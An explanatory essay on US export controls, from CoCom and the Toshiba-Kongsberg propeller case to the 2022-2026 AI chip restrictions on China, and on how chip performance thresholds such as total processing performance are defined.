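# Export controls on militarily useful technology, and how AI computing power affects the US-China balance of power

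## What export controls are and what they are for

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, users or uses. As early as the eighteenth century, Britain banned exports of textile machinery, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to evade the ban. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress gave the president power over exports of military equipment, and it became a lasting part of peacetime policy during the Cold War. Since October 2022, its most contested use has been to try to keep China from buying the chips that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence.

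The argument for those chip controls is that they should leave China with less computing power, which should mean weaker AI, which should in turn mean less military, scientific and economic strength. Any of those steps can fail. The argument can also go wrong from the start, because people who agree that a control "worked" may have quite different results in mind.

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The best-known are Nvidia's, such as the H100. An AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer repeatedly feeds the model data, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error, often using thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model on chips in a data centre, for example to answer a chatbot user's question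 or carry out a software agent's task. Computing power for either purpose is called compute. Developers pay most of the cost of training before a model has any users, while the cost of inference grows with use.

### How a control works

AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of dual-use goods. The State Department handles most weapons exports, and the Treasury administers sanctions. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes the rules that determine whether an exporter needs a licence, or official permission, for a sale.

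How the United States controls an export depends largely on the item and the destination country. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. Licensing policy varies by country. Almost nothing may go to North Korea. For other countries, officials may weigh each application on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve.

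Under end-user and end-use controls, a product that is not on the control list may still need a licence if the buyer takes part in weapons proliferation or the product is going to a military use. Export controls also cover knowledge, so showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American laboratory counts as an export under the law. BIS reviewed 1,320 licence applications of this kind in 2019, about 44 per cent of them for Chinese nationals.

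The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any export license application, normally within 30 days, and disagreements can go through a series of committees up to the president. A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Controls on a machine's technical specifications are easier to check than controls on its end use. An inspector can compare the machine with its technical description before it ships, but a promise about end use covers the years after delivery, when the machine is in a building the inspector may never enter.

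### Purposes and limits in American law

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. Congress had repeatedly let earlier statutes lapse, and for most of the period from 1994 to 2018 presidents kept export controls in force with emergency powers.

Section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out the policy behind American export controls. The government may restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security, or where necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". The section's more specific purposes include preventing the use of items in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and threatening military programmes, protecting human rights, and preserving "the qualitative military superiority of the United States".

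Two of these phrases matter most in the argument over AI chips. "Military potential" covers more than weapons, since a country's potential includes its factories, engineers and computers. "Qualitative military superiority" is a relative standard, so a control can serve it by keeping the United States ahead, even if no one can identify a specific weapon that the item would have improved. The section does not list bargaining as a purpose, although "foreign policy" is broad enough to include it.

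The same section also sets limits. Officials may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary". They must keep assessing the effect on American technological leadership, which according to the statute requires firms that are "competitive in global markets". They should coordinate with allies, because controls shared by several countries are the most effective, and they should use unilateral controls on widely available goods only to protect specific American interests. Under the closing paragraph, the government may use its authority only to further all these objectives together. A control that protects military superiority may well cause an American company to lose its market, so officials must balance the objectives without a formula for doing so.

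Foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, has a more exact test. According to Fergusson and colleagues, an item is available abroad when a non-American supplier offers comparable quality, the target country can obtain it, and the quantity is large enough to make the American control ineffective. A foreign substitute that performs worse, or whose maker can fill only a fraction of the orders, does not meet the test.

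These limits serve security as well as commerce, because a firm that loses foreign sales has less to spend on the research that maintains a technological lead. *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies' 1987 review of American controls, accordingly placed the economic vitality of the non-communist world and the health of the domestic technological base alongside the aim of impeding the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the review also found that American controls had contributed to a view of the United States as an unreliable supplier. Washington's attempts to control gas and oil equipment over its allies' objections had made that view more credible.

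### Three aims that need different evidence

Officials often cite the purposes of an export control together. Three of these purposes need separate treatment, because each calls for a different kind of control and a different test of success.

The narrowest purpose is to keep an item out of weapons. The control succeeds if the weapon goes without the part, performs worse or arrives late, and the evidence comes from captured equipment and from intelligence on particular programmes. Civilian trade in the item can continue as long as buyers keep their promises about how it will be used. But even a small leak can defeat the control, because a weapons laboratory may need only a handful of machines, and one false declaration can supply them.

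Slowing a rival's whole technological base is a larger undertaking. Civilian trade becomes a concern in itself, because a country builds up its engineers, suppliers and experience through civilian industry. Smuggling matters less, since a few shipments do not equip an industry. The control's success is measured by how much later the rival reaches a given capability than it would have without the control. Analysts cannot observe this delay directly, so they have to estimate how fast the rival would otherwise have moved. They must also allow for the possibility that the control speeds the rival up by giving its own manufacturers a protected market, which means the control could fail even if it stopped every shipment.

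A government may also want to impose costs or gain leverage. Costs can be counted, at least in principle. The Los Angeles Times account of the 1987 review cites Defense Department studies of what the controls were costing Moscow. They estimated that access to the withheld technology would have saved the Soviet armed forces $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have needed $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra defence spending to keep up. The American figure is 14.6 times the Soviet one at both ends of the range, so it seems to have been calculated with a single assumed multiplier, and its reliability depends on that assumption.

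Export controls can also be used as leverage to get another government to change its conduct. This works only if the government imposing the controls is willing to lift them in return, which makes leverage hard to combine with a policy of delay. A government that may trade a control away next year can't rely on it to secure a ten-year lead, but if it will keep the control whatever the rival does, the rival has no reason to concede anything.

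### CoCom and the case for guarding know-how

Early in the Cold War, the United States hardly needed to choose among these aims, because the Export Control Act of 1949 served them all by imposing a near-embargo on the communist countries. But its allies could still sell whatever it withheld, so the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland.

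According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), CoCom was not based on a treaty and had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Its members kept three secret lists, covering atomic, military and dual-use goods. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed an exception, which in principle required the consent of every other member. CoCom had no penalties of its own and relied on each member's customs officers and police for enforcement.

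In a 1976 case, an American manufacturer, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then reversed its decision after learning that the Soviets could buy comparable presses from France. The other CoCom members turned the request down because France had never admitted to selling any. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviets very likely got their presses anyway. The allies also had more at stake in trade with the East, which Wrubel puts at 2 to 6 per cent of the larger European countries' total trade, against 1.7 per cent of American exports.

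Because the West could not impose a full embargo, it had to decide what most needed protection. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) gave the fullest answer. It came from a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that protecting design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than protecting finished products. Know-how stays with the recipient after a product would have worn out, and becomes the base for later advances.

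The task force ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Factories delivered ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked at the top. Plain product sales ranked near the bottom, along with trade exhibits, because taking a product apart rarely reveals how it was made. It still judged that one class of hardware, "keystone" equipment, deserved strict control. Keystone equipment is the specialised machine that completes a production line otherwise made up of general-purpose tools.

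The Bucy report's stated objective was lead time, which makes its approach a policy of delay. The report also acknowledged that controls can achieve little delay. When two countries are on the same path of gradual improvement, the gap narrows whatever the controls, since the leader has to find its own way while the follower also learns from what has leaked out. Controls work best around a sudden leap, when few people understand the new method. The task force therefore proposed to deny any technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer and to consider approving gradual ones. It also wanted a much shorter list, but by the 1980s, according to Wrubel, the Defense Department's own list of critical technologies ran to 800 pages.

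Bucy and his colleagues did not trust promises about end use. Sellers had to report their own customers' violations, which few had any reason to do. Buyers of large computers sometimes accepted resident inspectors and monthly accounts of machine time, but even then nobody could be sure of detecting military work. Civilian computing also trained programmers who could later apply their skills to military projects. The task force preferred to judge a product by its "intrinsic utility", or what it enables the user to do.

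These conclusions call for some caution because executives from Texas Instruments, Intel, General Electric and McDonnell Douglas sat on the task force and its subcommittees. The recommendations suited such companies, giving them more freedom to sell products and more protection for the methods on which they competed. That does not make the reasoning wrong, but the reasoning fits AI chips badly. A chip is a finished product, and a buyer learns little about making chips from owning one. But in a data centre it is also production equipment, because it is used to train models, and it would rank high on the test of intrinsic utility.

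### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules involved keystone equipment almost exactly as Bucy's task force had defined it. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading firm, looking for machines to cut large propellers. The firm took the request to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba held 50.8 per cent. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million, each two storeys high and able to shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that guided them. Four smaller machines followed in 1983 for $10.7 million.

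CoCom barred sales of milling machines that could move along more than two axes under independent control. Toshiba Machine's large machines had nine, which let the cutter follow the twisted surface of a blade, and its smaller ones had five. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for civilian use by an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machinery, but the equipment went to a Leningrad shipyard.

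Propellers mattered because the United States tracked Soviet submarines by sound. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that a blade makes noise as it cuts through the uneven wake behind the hull, and that computer-controlled tools can reproduce a precise shape without the imperfections that add to the noise. A navy can also fit a better propeller to an old submarine, whereas most other silencing has to be installed during construction. The Soviets did not need to copy the tools, because one or two could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance.

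The affair became public in 1987. Wrubel records one Pentagon official's estimate that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare in response. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that NATO's detection range had shrunk from 200 miles to 10. The navy secretary, John Lehman, had already testified that the Soviets "have closed the gap" (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, The Christian Science Monitor).

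Others doubted that the machines had made the submarines quieter. Toshiba's lawyers reported that the company's staff had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, though Toshiba had a financial interest in the dispute, since it was fighting to keep $2.3 billion of annual American sales. An American official replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*, that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". But American officials later gave conflicting statements on whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Wrubel adds that they came to think the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, and the nine-axis machines those for aircraft carriers. The prevailing view in Tokyo was that the Pentagon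 had inflated the threat, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Was Toshiba Flap a U.S. Bid to Horn In on Fighter Deal?*

Soviet engineers had evidently begun to silence onboard machinery without Toshiba's help. The Victor III, the first Soviet submarine whose quietness surprised the US Navy, entered service in 1978. The first two nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were running by late 1984. The Soviets also had a new reason to make their submarines quieter, because the American spy John Walker had passed Moscow naval secrets that showed how easily the Americans could follow them.

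The machines may still have helped make Soviet submarines quieter. In 1984 the chief of naval operations testified that the navy was still finding Victor III submarines by low-frequency sound, and spoke of listening for the beat of the propeller blades. Better propellers would have weakened one of the main signals that remained. Both developments probably contributed to the Akula, a class that appeared in the mid-1980s and was almost as quiet as American submarines.

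Nobody has shown publicly how much it owed to the sale. King's College London reports damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. The $30 billion figure looks like the price of an entire new generation of anti-submarine equipment, and the propellers can account for only part of that. Washington circulated the figure while it was seeking damages from Japan and Norway.

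Measured against the three aims, the control failed completely to keep a machine tool out of military production. As a means of delay, it fell short by perhaps seven or ten years, or considerably fewer. As for cost, the Soviets paid about $28 million for eight machines, while the United States faced a bill many times larger by any estimate.

The legal consequences were mild. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The time limit for prosecuting the original sale had run out, so the court could convict them only for supplying parts and software afterwards. Japan and Norway moved to tighten their laws.

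### From Wassenaar to the largest possible lead

CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it later in the decade. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but Fergusson and colleagues note that, unlike CoCom's members, they cannot block one another's sales. Russia, once CoCom's chief target, was a founding member of Wassenaar.

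By then American policy had shifted towards the narrowest aim. Under George H. W. Bush, the government extended controls on end uses and end users to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons and missiles. For commercial technology such as chips, it was enough to stay ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that older policy in a September 2022 speech at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry. He said the United States had kept to a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". According to the White House transcript, he then said, "That is not the strategic environment we are in today." For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

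Under a sliding scale, each new generation of American chips makes an older one safe to sell, so American firms can keep selling to foreign customers. Under a standard of the largest possible lead, there is a case for withholding an older chip for as long as it helps the rival catch up, even if a better one exists. This new standard is also hard to reconcile with a statute that allows controls "only to the extent necessary", because the standard does not specify how much of a lead is enough.

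Sullivan also included the third aim, citing the restrictions that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia that year. He credited them with forcing the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers. He argued that export controls could go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He did not say which of these results should come first if they conflicted, or what China could do to get a restriction lifted. The Commerce Department issued its first sweeping controls on AI chips for China the following month.

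## Why the AI chip controls cover all of China

Before the autumn of 2022, a Chinese company with no known military ties could usually buy the best American AI chips. The US government blocked sales only to particular buyers, such as weapons laboratories and military research centres. The October 2022 rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and BIS said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

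### The reasons in the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. The bureau said China was also using them in autonomous military systems, including those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Chinese weapons designers, according to the bureau, used them for calculations to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles. Its final reason was that Chinese authorities were using AI to monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

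These uses differ in how much computing they need and in who buys it. A nuclear weapons laboratory can run its simulations on a single large machine, while an AI planning system used throughout an army could need many chips running all day. The buyers for surveillance are mostly police forces and their suppliers, which are civilian, so even a perfect ban on sales to military customers would not have covered them.

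BIS presented all these uses as things China was already doing. It also quoted the US intelligence agencies' 2021 forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but that forecast is little evidence of how much the chips contribute to the warheads.

### From military buyers to every buyer

The case for banning civilian sales depends on both the chips' military uses and military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian sector and its armed forces. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explained the reasoning that month in the center's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

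The case for covering all of China starts from an aim that few in Washington dispute, keeping American chips out of Chinese military use. Because of military-civil fusion, Chinese technology companies have close ties to the armed forces, and a seller cannot reliably tell a civilian order from a military one. After delivery, the buyer can resell a chip or rent out time on it, and the same processor can rank shopping results or model a missile. A buyer's promise about end use therefore gives little assurance. If any civilian sale may lead to military use, the only sure way to prevent that use is to stop all sales. Allen wrote that the administration had "essentially given up on trying to thread the needle" between trade and security.

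Until June 2020, a licence exception let American companies ship certain sensitive goods to most civilian customers in China and other countries of concern without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) abolished the exception, on the grounds that exporters could no longer easily tell who would end up using their goods. The bureau cited enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had passed American goods to military users. Officials would now review each sale in advance, but they could still approve it. The chip controls, introduced two years later, carry a presumption of denial, which implies that officials can't tell civilian from military buyers either, even with intelligence reports.

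In the 2022 rule, BIS made the point about military-civil fusion most explicitly when discussing Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. It wrote that fusion makes it harder "to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". When discussing sales of the chips themselves, it referred more generally to the risk of misuse.

A ban on selected buyers will leak, but a ban on all buyers might not leak much less, and the difference might not be worth the lost trade. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, found that the PLA was ordering American-designed AI chips through intermediaries. In June 2022 it concluded that controls on particular users were probably insufficient and suggested restricting chips by their technical features. It also warned that an embargo on all chip exports to China would alienate partner countries and endanger the American chip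 industry. The October rule was narrower than such an embargo because it covered only the most powerful chips, though it applied to every buyer in China.

### The Xeon case

Allen's main evidence against a narrower ban was the attempt to keep Intel's processors from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university that had used them to build Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship more Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for Chinese supercomputer projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Officials refused the licence late that autumn, according to China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

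In February 2015 the US government put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that it listed them because Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were probably being used for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS still promised to judge licence applications case by case.

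Allen says that the policy ended direct sales but was "completely ineffective" against shell companies, and that NUDT's new supercomputers kept using the latest banned Xeons. The claim about shell companies has some support. The law firm Winston & Strawn reported that BIS added four aliases to NUDT's entry in 2019 because the university had used them since the original listing.

NUDT's best-known machines fit Allen's account less well. When the university upgraded Tianhe-2 in 2017, it kept older Intel chips as the main processors but replaced the Intel accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, with its own design. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017) reports that the replacement took about two years and that the new chip roughly matched Intel's model at the time. The upgrade nearly doubled the machine's peak speed.

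Later machines moved further from Intel. Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers, lists NUDT's 2021 prototype as running on FT-2000V processors. Its successor, Tianhe-3, uses processors from the Chinese designer Phytium, according to the article *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*

So the university probably got round the ban, but it also learned to do without the banned part. TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93-petaflop machine* credits the embargo with prompting a more concerted Chinese effort to develop such chips. A ban on the whole country could make this problem worse, because Chinese chip designers would gain a national market as well as a few military customers. Allen accepted that objection and thought it explained why the October rule also restricted chip design software and manufacturing equipment.

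The China Academy of Engineering Physics, a nuclear weapons laboratory, is a clearer example of leakage. It has been on the American blacklist since 1997, yet its research papers described computers with Intel Xeon processors and Nvidia graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* reports that The Wall Street Journal found the papers. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told the newspaper that enforcing the restrictions on transactions overseas was "insanely difficult", according to Wccftech's *Intel & NVIDIA Chips Still In Use Openly For Chinese Military*.

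But the graphics cards were from GeForce, Nvidia's line for personal computers, and the October 2022 rule still allowed the general sale of chips designed for individual computers. A country-wide ban on data-centre chips would not have kept such cards from the laboratory.

The wider ban has not cut off the blacklisted buyers either. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes one that was still being supplied four years later. But the ban does change where the chips come from. When dealers could legally import AI chips, a military laboratory needed only a reseller inside China. Now someone has to smuggle the chips across a border, which raises the price and limits the quantity. This is a much more serious obstacle for a company that wants a hundred thousand chips than for a laboratory that wants twenty. The country-wide ban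 is therefore better suited to slowing Chinese AI as a whole than to keeping chips out of weapons programmes, even though most of the official reasons for it concerned weapons programmes.

### How much the PLA draws on civilian computing

If the ban mainly restricts civilian companies, its military value depends on how much the PLA gets from them. The PLA may, for example, rent their computing power. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years and found several requests for cloud computing.

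In a July 2024 request, a unit sought 10 million core hours from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour. The Intel processors in the upgraded Tianhe-2 have about 427,000 cores in total, so they could have filled the order in roughly a day.

That is not much, but it is a single request, and an army presumably does not advertise its most sensitive work. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in saying so, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them, for security reasons. Many of the documents do require domestic technology, although others specify Nvidia chips.

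The PLA can also use AI models that civilian companies have already trained. Its units have asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, for uses including translation, flight path analysis and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. Many of these models were trained on American-designed chips. The PLA doesn't need to acquire those chips to use the models, and running a finished model for a few users takes far less computing power than training it. The PLA could therefore depend on a great deal of civilian compute while using very little of it directly.

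In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, who advises on China and technology policy at a business consultancy, doubts that military-civil fusion is as strong a reason for the controls as Washington claims. He calls it "a fairly vague and diffuse policy" of a kind that all armed forces pursue. BIS conceded in 2020 that many countries try to align civilian and defence technology. Triolo adds that no military is known to have gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, and that there is no evidence that DeepSeek works directly for the Chinese government.

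That last point is compatible with the procurement documents, because DeepSeek publishes its models and a PLA unit can run one without the company's help. But if the PLA can download a model, the policy of fusion hardly matters, since any army could do the same. This leaves the broader claim that China's armed forces benefit when China has a strong AI industry, which is very likely true, as it is of many other industries.

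### The small yard

On its own, this reasoning has no obvious limit. If Russia's army can use chips from dishwashers, as Sullivan claimed, then dishwashers also count as military supplies. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) applies the reasoning to AI, treating every sale to China of advanced AI chips, or of the machines that make them, as help for the Chinese armed forces.

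The Biden administration limited its controls by a principle it called "small yard, high fence", which meant guarding a few critical technologies tightly and leaving other trade alone. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS as an under secretary of commerce, defended the October rule in these terms later that month in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said BIS had aimed at the "highest end subset" of chips and had no objection to China making the ones that go into airbags. That limit depends on officials judging which technologies matter most and continuing to leave the others alone. It doesn't follow from military-civil fusion, which applies to airbag chips as much as to any others.

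Triolo argues that the "small yard" of restricted technologies has grown. His weaker evidence is that officials named biotechnology and green technology as security concerns alongside chips and AI, but naming a field does not restrict its exports. His evidence on technical thresholds is stronger. The October rule treated 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing as advanced when the leading chipmakers had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers generally mean newer methods). And when an audience member asked Estevez whether the limit on AI chips would rise as the technology improved, he called it a floor and said he expected to keep it where it was. If the limit stays fixed, the controls will cover more ordinary products every year as chips improve.

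Defenders of the controls can reply that several of the extensions were responses to avoidance, which is different from widening the range of technology under control. Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to fit under the American limits, and officials restricted the new version each time. Estevez had predicted that China would try to get round the rule and that BIS would look for ways to stop it. In an editor's note, the Asia Society, which published Triolo's essay, gives the defenders' more basic argument that advanced computing could shape future military balances, so limiting China's access is prudent even at a high and rising economic cost.

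That explains the controls on redesigned AI chips well enough, but it does less to explain the Entity List. BIS has added more than a thousand Chinese companies to the list since 2022, by Triolo's count. One was the memory-chip maker YMTC, added partly because it might supply Huawei, which was already listed. Triolo says the products involved were memory chips for consumer devices such as smartphones. Each extension of this kind follows sensibly from the one before, but together they can make the controls very broad. Triolo also says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls, which leaves officials without a measure of when an extension is no longer worthwhile.

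Asked about quantum computing, biotechnology and AI software, Estevez said he would bet on new controls.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls on at least one product, agreeing to allow licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. According to Triolo, the permitted customers would be leading private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. In effect, the US government has gone back to separating civilian from military buyers, which it had treated as hopeless in its 2022 policy. In October 2026 a blacklisted university with close PLA ties bought H200s anyway, according to procurement records described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

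### Security or containment

The Chinese government regards the controls as economic containment presented as a security measure. Triolo, who has some sympathy with that view, says it is plausible from Beijing's perspective because China's AI plans focus on spreading the technology through the economy, with a goal of 90 per cent integration by 2030. Limiting computing power therefore also limits growth. He thinks the controls now appear to be mostly, if not entirely, meant to slow China's development, and that this strengthens the hardliners in Beijing who want to cut economic ties.

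Estevez denied that the rule was about the "economic destruction of China" and said his decisions were "purely about national security". He also said the administration was not seeking to decouple the two economies.

Estevez's other answers that day were less reassuring. A questioner from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, suggested that the rule might harm China's economy more than its military, and asked whether BIS had weighed the two effects. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He also said he did not balance trade against security at all, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that directs officials to fully consider how controls affect the American economy.

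He was no clearer about what China could do to have the controls lifted. He said his review of China policy would be finished "when the Chinese change their behavior", but later said that changing their behaviour was not his job. When pressed, he listed conditions, including that China stop threatening its neighbours, abusing human rights, stealing intellectual property and using economic coercion. No Chinese government is likely to meet all of these conditions to regain access to the chips.

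Allen favoured the policy but described it more broadly than Estevez did, as an attempt to strangle large parts of the Chinese technology industry "with an intent to kill". *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a critical article in Foreign Affairs, said the administration had in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

The two descriptions of the policy overlap. American law allows controls on goods that add to another country's "military potential". If a national AI industry counts as military potential, then slowing that industry is a security measure that works through economic harm. Estevez could sincerely deny wanting to ruin China's economy while running a policy meant to hold back an important part of it. The exemption for ordinary chips is good evidence that he did not want to hold back the whole economy.

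The 2022 rule gave a Chinese AI company no practical way to show that its work was harmless and buy the chips, which is the strongest evidence for Beijing's view. But Beijing has also helped prevent companies from offering such proof. Estevez complained that the Chinese authorities had not cooperated with end-use checks, in which American officials visit a buyer and examine its equipment and records. The Commerce Department's January 2026 terms for H200 sales required buyers to reveal their customers, and Triolo thought Beijing was unlikely to let them comply.

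## How the rules measure and restrict AI computing power

To apply a goal like "as large of a lead as possible", exporters and inspectors need a number they can compare with a chip's data sheet. For AI chips, the main one is total processing performance (TPP). BIS has used the same basic measure since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed the limits, the measurements used alongside them and the buyers they apply to, and not all of these changes have favored a larger lead.

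### The formula

TPP is a chip's peak arithmetic speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers usually advertise total operations, so in practice the calculation is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, the number of binary digits in each number.

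Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by choosing a different length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the results for different lengths differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also have to leave out advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip half its work because many of the numbers are zero.

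Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of four chips give these results:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory, and link speed is how fast it can exchange data with neighbouring chips. Neither affects TPP, but both shaped much of the later history of the rules. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP even though the H200 is better for many jobs. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

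### Link speed and the chips just under the limit

The 2022 rule set its limit at 4,800, just below the A100, but it applied only to chips that also had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Chips that train a model together have to combine their results after every step, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. The link-speed requirement therefore meant that the rule covered chips suited to supercomputers but spared gaming graphics cards.

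Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that failed one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with its links slowed in the same way. The H800 had more than three times the TPP limit, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the autumn of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model and wrote its own software to get round the slow links. The link limit made Chinese developers spend extra engineering time, a much smaller obstacle than BIS had intended.

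The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test. From November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. That closed the gap Nvidia had used, but a TPP threshold alone would have opened another. A designer could have divided an H100 into four small chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and a customer could have bought four times as many.

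BIS addressed this with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have the same density, since its speed and area would both be a quarter as large. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The A100's density is about 6.0, so officials seem to have chosen this threshold, too, to cover the A100. A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

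Nvidia responded with the H20, which is as large as the H100 but lacks most of its arithmetic capacity. This gives it a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second.

The H20 is poor for training AI models but rather good for inference, or running them. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory but does relatively little arithmetic on it, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can answer. A limit on arithmetic therefore restricts training more than inference. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Those controls applied to memory sold separately, which Chinese chipmakers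 needed for their own products, but not to the memory already inside an H20.

In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, and exporters could expect approval for most of them. But BIS would presume denial for any buyer whose parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). That presumption applied, for example, to a Chinese company's office in Dubai.

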